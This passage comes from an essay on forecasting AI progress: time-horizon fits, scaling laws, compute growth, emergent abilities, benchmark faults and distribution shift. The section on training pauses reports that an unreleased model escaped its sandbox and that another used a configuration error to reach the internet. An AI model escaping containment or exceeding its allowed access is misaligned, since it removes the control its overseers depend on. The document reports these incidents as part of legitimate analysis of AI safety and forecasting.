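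Akaike weights, which divide support between competing curves after a penalty for extra parameters, seem to favor the hyperbola for the human-relative horizon, with 0.99 against 0.01 for the exponential. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the two are practically tied, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. The hyperbola projects that systems will overtake METR's participants at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if better-motivated people would have succeeded on 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The weights depend heavily on which models are included, according to the post, whose analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

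The measure is also extremely unstable. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and a system has a 50% horizon of three hours:

| Slope of the system's curve | 80% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.5 | 11 minutes | 2 days |
| 0.45 | 8 minutes | 32 days |
| 0.42 | 7 minutes | 359 years |

The system in the last row fails more often on short tasks than the one in the first row, yet its human-relative horizon is hundreds of thousands of times longer. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes, but its curve was so flat that its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. A different human baseline gives 35.9 minutes, according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. A hyperbola fitted to such numbers is very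 weak evidence of an approaching explosion.

More data would help less than one might hope. Li and colleagues study an idealised model in which each improvement multiplies ability by a fixed factor and makes the next improvement come sooner. They ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell this from a steady pace. The observer times every improvement exactly and knows in advance both the starting pace and the size of the possible acceleration. The answer is approximately

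n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the pace with each improvement, and z is 1.64 for a 5% chance of error in either direction. With improvements of 10% each and the paper's illustrative values, ℓ is 0.037 and n is about 29. Those 29 improvements would take about 11 months on average, and ability in the model becomes infinite after about 17. Real observers see only occasional model releases and noisy scores, so they would probably need longer still.

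### Predicting the bend

If the data can't show where growth will level off, one option is to check how earlier forecasts turned out. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) lists three that predicted flattening too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook did the same with the growth of solar power. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues first because the next model released was far above their curve.

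Alexander picked these examples because they erred in the same direction, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives a case where growth did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation, because nobody had enough reason to pay for another. An engineer who knew the engines could have predicted the limit better than someone who had only the chart.

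Alexander proposes using Lindy's Law for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has an x/(t + x) chance of ending within the next x years. He dates the AI trend from 2019, so t is 7 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The result depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time it changed shape, and Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. That makes the trend's age, a, about two years when Alexander wrote, and the chance of another change within two years about 50%. That change could be a speed-up as easily as a slowdown. Lindy's Law is a sensible guard against assuming that growth must end today, but its percentages reflect little more than our ignorance of when the trend will change.

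*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. It modelled them with a Bertalanffy-Richards process, whose curve is like the logistic except that growth can start to slow before or after the halfway point. In backtests, the model's central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of what happened, even for forecasts decades ahead, made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread.

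At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is just 5% below the matching exponential, so a technology's own early data could not support forecasts that good. The remaining information presumably comes from the shapes of other S-curves. The method does not seem to need a known ceiling. Its 90% interval for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range that would make little sense if the ceiling were fixed in advance. Wagenvoort and colleagues also find that even the most aggressive official scenarios for solar are too pessimistic, which supports Alexander's example.

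This success is hard to apply to AI capabilities. All 120 technologies had matured, so the researchers knew that each had levelled off and could determine in hindsight when it had been at 5%. Most also spread through a population or market of limited size. Nobody knows whether time horizons have a comparable limit, and there is no similar set of completed curves for machine ability to learn from.

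*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues published in 2022, provides a formula for trends that change direction. An ordinary scaling law says that error falls as a power of the training data or compute, x. The formula multiplies this by one extra factor for each bend. With a single bend, it is

error = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the error that scaling cannot remove, d is the position of the bend, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Far below d, the extra factor is almost exactly 1 for any value of c₁.

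With c₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = −0.2, the error falls steadily before the bend and stops falling after it. A fairly sharp bend, with f = 0.3, raises the reducible part of the error above the old trend by 0.003% at a tenth of d and by 58% at ten times d. A gentler bend, with f = 1, already raises it by about 2% at a tenth of d, which a large and precise test might detect.

A forecaster can fit the formula once the curve has begun to bend. Before then, almost any values of d and c₁ fit equally well, including values with no slowdown. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that trend extrapolation can predict neither breakthroughs nor plateaus.

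## The causes behind the trend and whether they persist

To predict a plateau before it shows in the scores, a forecaster has to know how much of the progress came from each of three factors: better methods, more data and more computing power. These normally improve together, so a chart of frontier scores doesn't show how much each contributed. Karpathy separated their effects on a small scale in 2022, when he rebuilt the ZIP-code network of 1989 and then changed its methods and its data.

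### The 1989 network with later methods

Karpathy could not find the original digits, so he simulated them with MNIST. He shrank its images to 16 by 16 pixels and selected 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy of the 1989 network misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. The improvement may come entirely from the data, since MNIST is easier to read. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out.

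He then added later methods one after another, and separately tried a larger training set:

| Version of the network | Test digits misread out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| + error measure based on the probability of the right digit | 87 |
| + newer training algorithm | 72 |
| + training digits shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| + dropout and simpler units | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 network, 50,000 training digits | 54 |
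| All the later methods, 50,000 training digits | 24 |

Dropout switches off random units during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any one. The first two changes may have done nothing, because chance alone would move a count of about 80 errors by around nine. Shifting the digits gave the biggest gain, which fits Keysers's conclusion that handling variation in handwriting matters more than the choice of algorithm.

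Better methods alone cut the errors from 82 to 32 (61%), and about seven times as much data alone cut them from 82 to 54 (34%). If the two effects were independent, combining them would leave about 21 errors (82 × 32/82 × 54/82). Karpathy got 24 with both, so the effects were nearly independent on this task.

The comparison slightly overstates the gains from both better methods and more data. Karpathy looked at the test errors while choosing his methods, and he trained on the larger dataset for 100 passes instead of 23. That network was therefore trained on about 30 times as many examples, counting repeats, although he had found that extra passes over the smaller dataset did not help much.

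The third cause is computing power. The original network took three days to train on a workstation, while the copy took 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times less. The extra speed did not remove any errors by itself, but it let Karpathy try the later methods in minutes. Those methods needed almost four times as much training, so each attempt would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

Eventually he ran out of improvements that needed little extra computation. A tiny version of the transformer, the design behind language models, did worse than the old convolutional network. He noted that many inventions of the intervening 33 years help only in much larger networks, and concluded that further gains would need a bigger computer. How much better methods help therefore depends partly on how much computation is available to run them.

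Karpathy also projected the same lessons 33 years forward, explicitly assuming that they "remain invariant in time". Under that assumption, neural networks in 2055 would work in basically the same way, but models and datasets would be around ten million times larger. A personal computer would train a state-of-the-art model from 2022 in about a minute, and small changes to the model's methods would halve its errors.

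He doubted part of this himself. He wrote that training a new network for each task was already becoming outdated, and that people in 2055 would ask one enormous model to do the task instead. A forecaster in 1989 who extended the trend in digit recognisers would have missed that change.

### Predicting error from the amount of data

A chart over years mixes the effects of all the causes. Researchers can instead vary one input in an experiment and plot how the error falls as that input grows.

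The Bell Labs group did this with digits. Training a classifier on a full dataset could take weeks, and they wanted to know beforehand which designs deserved it. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed two formulas for a classifier trained on n examples:

test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

As the training set grows, the test error falls and the training error rises towards the same value, a. The training error rises because a larger set is harder to memorise. The two errors add up to 2a at every training-set size n, and their difference is 2b/n^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few small training runs are therefore enough to estimate a, b and α.

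Suppose a network trained on 10,000 examples misreads 2.0% of test digits and 0.4% of training digits. With 40,000 examples, it misreads 1.6% and 0.8%. The two errors add up to 2.4% in both cases, so a, the limit they both approach, is half that, or 1.2%. Quadrupling the data halved the gap between them, so the exponent α is 0.5. With 160,000 examples the gap would halve again and the test error would be 1.4%, but no amount of data would bring it below 1.2%.

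Cortes and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of LeNet. From three runs on smaller samples, they predicted that, with all 60,000 digits, the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They then spent three weeks training it, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

They also warned against choosing a classifier by its performance on a small sample. The curves for different classifiers can cross, so the best one at 10,000 examples may be worse than another at 15,000. Harder tasks tended to have both a higher a and a smaller α, so their error leveled off at a higher value and took longer to get there.

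The prediction worked under favourable conditions. The network, task and source of the digits stayed the same, and the amount of data grew to only a few times that used in the largest of the small runs. A new design changes the value of a, so the curve for a 1993 network cannot be used to predict the error of the networks that replaced it.

### Scaling laws for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves for language models. They measured loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), about 14%.

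When neither data nor model size held training back, the loss followed a power law in training compute, C:

loss = (C₀/C)^0.05

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Some trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so the pattern was far better established than any trend in benchmark scores.

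The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and its successors followed this pattern. They were very large and were trained on comparatively little data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their fitted formulas was

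loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of words or word pieces in the training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and had learned from 300 billion word pieces. Chinchilla, the new one, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion word pieces, for roughly the same compute.

The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Limited training data accounts for 0.25 of Gopher's loss and limited model size for only 0.05, so Gopher was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, with 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

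The 2020 curve fitted its own data very well but still led developers to use compute inefficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to how Kaplan's group had adjusted the learning rate, the size of each step in training. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the difference between the two groups' results mainly to other details, including how the earlier study had counted the computation in a model's last layer. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the fitted numbers in the formula above were somewhat inaccurate, though the advice to increase model size and data together still held.

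The two formulas also differ in how low the loss can go. The first allows a loss of 1, given a very large amount of computation, while the second sets a minimum of 1.69 however much computation is used, because the next word is partly unpredictable.

### How fast the inputs have grown

A scaling law tells us what more compute would do, and a forecast in years also needs the rate at which compute grows. That rate has changed before. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated how long training compute took to double:

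| Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

Extending the first trend from 2010 would have predicted that training compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2022, but at the second rate it grew about 40-million-fold. The almost six decades of data in the first row did not indicate that the rate would change.

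One earlier study found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while another found that its growth nearly stalled between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to a group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used far more compute than the rest. A single trend line fitted to data up to 2018 is steeper because it includes the jump to this group, and a line that starts after the jump leaves it out. They admit that their division between regular and large systems is partly a judgement call.

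The current estimates come mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026, and from spending figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*:

| Input | Growth per year | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 43-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 3.3-fold |
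| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 27-fold |

Epoch AI's interval for the 5-fold rate is 4 to 6. Growth in spending (3.5, second row) multiplied by improvement in chips (1.49, third row) gives 5.2, which roughly accounts for the rate. Most of the growth therefore comes from companies spending more, and a small part from better chips. If spending on training stopped growing, compute would double about every 21 months, almost exactly the pace before 2010.

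Spending can't keep quadrupling every year for long. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. At that rate of growth, it would pass $2.5 trillion a year in late 2029.

The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer, and run times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a run that lasts too long ends up using outdated chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

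After that, the largest run's share of new chips would have to double every year to sustain 5-fold growth. A share of 5% would reach 80% in four years. Without longer runs or a faster expansion of clusters, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold.

Limits from power and construction are easier to foresee. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about 2.1 years to build, so one started in December 2026 would be finished in early 2029. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the computing power of the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year. Training runs could exceed the capacity of a single site if developers spread them over several.

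Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends in compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. That seems plausible for power and chips, but training compute can keep growing at the 5-fold rate only if several of the slower inputs speed up or a few training runs take far more of the total. The rate is also getting harder to check because leading developers now seldom publish how much compute they use for training. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

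Slower growth in compute would greatly flatten a curve plotted over years, even if the scaling law held perfectly. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, loss falls by 7.7% a year if compute grows 5-fold annually, as it does today, but by only 2% if it grows 1.49-fold, the rate of chip improvement alone. Karpathy's 2055 date also depends on this growth rate. Making models and datasets each ten million times larger requires about 10^14 times as much training compute, which would take about 20 years to reach at today's rate and 80 with chip improvement alone.

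### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms could compensate for slower growth in compute. The usual measure is how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by 2.8 every year. When Ho and colleagues estimated the rate again on their linked scale, it was higher but still broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

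Karpathy's remark about inventions that help only in large networks suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. Forecasters often treat the two as independent when they extend their product, a 14-fold growth a year in "effective compute" (2.8 times 5). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing individual innovations from small models. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

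Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with scale. Progress in algorithms looked fast partly because developers kept building larger models, where those algorithms helped more. If compute growth slowed, measured efficiency gains would probably slow too, and a forecast that adjusted only for the slower compute growth would be too high.

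### Smooth causes and abrupt scores

A forecaster who predicts the inputs and the loss correctly can still be wrong about a benchmark score. If a problem requires ten correct steps, and a model independently gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves 0.9^10, or about 35%, of such problems. At 99% per step, it solves about 90%.

Now suppose that the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in training compute:

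| Relative training compute | Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

The first model would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all. But accuracy per step changes gradually from the first row to the third.

The same arithmetic can produce fast-growing time horizons. A model with a 10% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps, and one with a 1% error rate has a 50% chance of completing about 69. If the error rate keeps falling at a steady proportional rate, the length of tasks a model can complete grows exponentially. This calculation is too simple for real agents, which can notice a mistake and go back, so one failed step need not ruin the task.

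Wei, Tay and colleagues started a long dispute about such jumps with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. The paper already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement.

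Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring explained most of the apparent jumps in ability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required the whole answer to match exactly. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for each correct digit, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves.

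"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) deliberately produces an apparent emergent ability on MNIST. The accuracy of small LeNet-style networks rose gradually with their size. But when a network got credit only if it read every digit in a group correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger.

This settles less than the title suggests, because for someone who needs a ten-step proof or a working program, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and its jump is real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also found that even with scoring that gives partial credit, models stay at the level of guessing on some tasks until their loss falls below a threshold.

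Later studies looked for signs that a jump in ability was coming. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models briefly on a task and found that they began to improve at a smaller scale than models without that training. They used this to predict, in some cases, where a jump would occur for models with up to four times as much compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, that gives about ten months' warning.

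In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) added chance as a cause of sudden jumps in ability. When they trained identical small models from different random starting points, some learned a skill and others didn't. The share that learned it rose gradually with scale. A developer who trains one model at each size would see a sudden jump between a model that happened not to learn the skill and a larger one that did.

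### AI systems that do AI research

So far, people have developed the better methods. If AI systems take over that work, advances in AI will help cause further advances, and past rates of progress may no longer predict future ones.

Anthropic's evidence that this has started is mostly about code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports the company's claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges and that its engineers ship about eight times as much per quarter as they did a few years ago. Anthropic also says "We are not there yet" about AI that improves itself without people.

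Eight times as much code does not make research eight times faster. If a share f of the work speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If writing code took up half of research work and now goes 8 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. For the pace to double, writing code would have to have taken up 57% of the work. The rest of the work includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run, and the waiting depends on chips, which coding assistants don't supply. Some of the additional code produced with assistants may also be longer than it needs to be.

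Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. METR's October assessment of Anthropic partly supports this, but much of its evidence concerns unreleased models.

Public models don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described its Capabilities Index as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index could easily fail to show a recent change. If the pace had doubled in June, the frontier would have been only about 6 points above the old line by November, and one unusually strong or weak release can move the frontier by much of that amount.

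Benchmark scores may also overstate how useful models are for research. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so the result is only indirect evidence about what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

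Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI assistants give research a one-time gain or create a feedback loop. If assistants double the pace of research once and then improve no further, the trend line gets steeper but stays straight. For the line to keep curving upwards, each generation of models has to speed up work on the next by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. A single doubling, even a well-measured one, would be consistent with both cases.

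### Pauses in training

Developers can also choose to slow down, and hardly any extrapolations of scores or compute account for this. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

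OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's account in The Tribune.

Anthropic's delay is longer and had no such trigger. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November until at least January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

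On an index that gains 14 points a year, a six-week pause delays about 1.6 points of progress and an 11-day pause about 0.4. If the company then resumes at its old pace, its curve shifts later but keeps the same slope. The frontier might be delayed less, because it depends on the best model from any company, and a rival can set the next record during the pause. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find these pauses in the data.

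Other parts of Anthropic's plan could affect the slope. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time, but it may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

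Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If each generation takes six months, the wait makes the cycle at most 8% longer. If AI researchers cut the cycle to one month, the same wait could add almost half. It would also keep the cycle from shrinking towards zero, and Ord showed that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the cycle does shrink towards zero. But the rule is voluntary and applies to only one company.

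Amodei (2026), who announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the people who build and govern it can change the odds. They can also change how fast it advances. Lotz reports that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If governments enforced such a limit, capabilities would level off at a point that nobody could predict from past scores, chip sales or scaling laws.

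## What a test score says about ability outside the test

Even if the causes of progress persist and scores keep rising, forecasting what AI will do still requires inferring ability from scores. The US Census Bureau had a practical interest in that inference in 1992, because it wanted machines to read handwritten census forms. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) write in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* that Bureau staff had heard for almost three decades that such machines were "just around the technological corner". So the Bureau and NIST held a competition to find out whether they were.

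### The 1992 census competition

Competitors could train their systems on digits and letters written by census field workers. They later received a disc of unlabelled characters written by 500 high-school students, and twenty-six organisations submitted results from more than 45 systems. LeCun and colleagues recall that many competitors had error rates below 1% on digits they had held back from the training data, and were distressed to do much worse on the students' digits.

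Retellings sometimes put the error rate on the students' digits at about 10%, but that wasn't typical. The rates ran from 1.56% to 20.7%, and about half of the systems misread fewer than 5%. Competitors also chose their own training data and nobody supervised them, so these results can't isolate the cause of the drop. After the competition, NIST ran a more controlled comparison. It trained the same kind of classifier on digits from 450 writers in one group, then tested it on digits from other writers in both groups:

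| Training digits | Error on employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The top row is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on. The error is 5.1 percentage points higher on the students' digits than on the employees'. About 2.1 of those points remain even when the classifier is trained on students' digits (3.8% against 1.7%), so the students' digits were harder. The other 3 points come from training on employees' digits instead of students'. Testing the classifier on held-back employees' digits couldn't have revealed either problem.

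The students' handwriting was also more varied. For example, they wrote far more sevens with a bar through the stem. When Kodak added sevens like these to its training digits, its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. A classifier trained on the students' handwriting did about equally well on both groups.

NIST suspected two reasons why the employees' digits were so clean. One was motivation, since only 2,100 of 3,400 employees had returned the form, while the students had to fill it in during class. The other was the software that cut the forms into single characters. NIST had used an older program on the employees' forms, and it often failed when digits touched or overlapped. It extracted 53,449 of the roughly 65,000 digits on 500 of the employees' forms, while the newer program extracted 58,646 from the students' forms. If the missing digits were mostly difficult ones, the older program had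 made the employees' handwriting look neater than it was.

NIST did not prove this explanation, and it probably accounts for only part of the gap. If the newer program had recovered another 5,197 digits from the employees' forms, the classifier would have had to misread about 59% of them to raise the error rate from 1.7% to 6.8%.

A classifier's score can fall when the writers change, even if the new handwriting is no harder to read. On lower-case letters, the classifier misread 19.6% when it was trained and tested on employees' writing, and 19.2% when it was trained and tested on students' writing. The error rose to 23.5% when it was trained on employees and tested on students, and to 25.9% in the other direction. These results weaken the explanation that students wrote less carefully.

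The winning system, from the company OCR Systems, was trained on a much larger private collection instead of the employees' digits, so it had not been fitted to their neat style. Better training data probably helped it, though its algorithm may have mattered too. The German company AEG changed only its training data and gained less. Its error rate on the test fell from 3.4% to 2.9% after it retrained on its own collection.

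The winner's error rate of 1.56% was almost exactly that of a person who read the first 10,000 test digits at about two a second. But this comparison holds only if the machine has to classify every digit. According to curves that Wilkinson and colleagues fitted to the results, if each system had set aside the 10% of digits it classified with the least confidence, the winner would still have misread about 1.5% of the rest, and AEG's system only 0.7%. A census office with clerks to read the doubtful digits would therefore have done better with AEG's system, although that system made more than twice as many errors on the full test.

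The competition also covered only one step of the job. To process a census form, a machine must find the right box and separate the characters before it can read them. Many entries are longer than one digit. If errors were independent, a system that misreads 1.56% of digits would get 7.6% of five-digit ZIP codes wrong. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) addresses this with multi-digit benchmarks. In 1992, NIST advised buyers to test systems on their own material and warned them not to extrapolate from near-human results on single digits to unconstrained handwriting.

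### New photographs from the same source

A score can drop even when researchers try to keep the data the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website as the original makers, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Then they ran existing models on both versions:

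| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Weakest listed on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, they could reproduce the original accuracies almost exactly. The drops are too large to be chance, which would rarely move a score by more than a point with 10,000 images. Overfitting to the old test doesn't fit well either, because it should have hurt later models most, since researchers had tuned them against the old images for longer, but those models tended to lose less.

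The choice of images changed the best model's ImageNet score by nearly 11 points. The researchers compare this drop to about five years of progress in the field. Any claim that a model has outperformed people on such a test also depends on which images were chosen, much as the claim about census digits depended on who wrote them.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. On ImageNet, their accuracies in percent closely followed a straight line:

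new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The large negative number means that the old test overstated how well the models would do on new photographs. But a slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one, so the improvement was real.

Whether progress was slower on the new test than on the old one depends on the unit of measurement. Between AlexNet and the best model, the error rate fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the old test, a factor of 2.5, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new one, a factor of 2.0. Progress on the new test was slightly faster in percentage points, but about a quarter slower in halvings of the error, the usual measure for digit recognisers.

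A high score on a language test could also overstate a model's ability. By 2021, models had scored higher than people on SuperGLUE, yet Kiela and colleagues cited models that changed their answer when someone altered a single character or added a relevant sentence to a passage. They concluded that these models did not have human-level language ability.

The proposed alternative, testing a model on sentences that people write to fool it, errs in the opposite direction by understating the model's ability. In later rounds of one such project, people fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts, but the resulting test consisted mostly of the successful attempts. A model that scores below 50% on it could still be right most of the time in ordinary use. Predicting how often a model will fail at work requires test items that resemble the work, with the same share of difficult cases.

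### Faulty tests and remembered answers

The trend in test scores is informative about ability on other tasks as long as scores relate to that ability in the same way for old and new models. That relation changes if newer models have seen more of the test during training. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a fault in a program, and automatic checks determine whether the fix works. The tasks come from public software projects, so newer models may have seen more of them during training.

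The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, more slowly than before. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. These make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594), and OpenAI did not audit the rest.

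If no legitimate solution could pass those faulty checks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The six-point rise would then have closed more than two-thirds of the remaining gap to that ceiling, rather than a quarter of the gap to 100%. The apparent slowdown in the models could therefore be mostly a fault in the benchmark. The 84% ceiling is rough, because some correct solutions may happen to pass a faulty check.

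OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes from the benchmark. The faulty checks therefore bias scores, which is worse than adding random noise. They accept the original fix even where they reject other working ones, so a model that remembers it can outscore one that solves the problem independently. Gains above about 84% could easily come from memory.

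OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A company whose models compete on these benchmarks has some reason to blame the tests for its models' failures. But outsiders can check whether a test rejects a working program, so this evidence is more reliable than most of what developers report about their own models. Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and a forecast that joins scores from the two benchmarks would be affected by the different faults in each.

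### How realistic METR's tasks are

METR's time horizons avoid a fixed ceiling by adding longer tasks, but those tasks may not resemble work. Witkin argues that they don't in *Against the METR graph*, an article for the publication Transformer. He starts from differences that METR's own researchers had listed. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and the environment usually doesn't change unless the system changes it. Few tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource.

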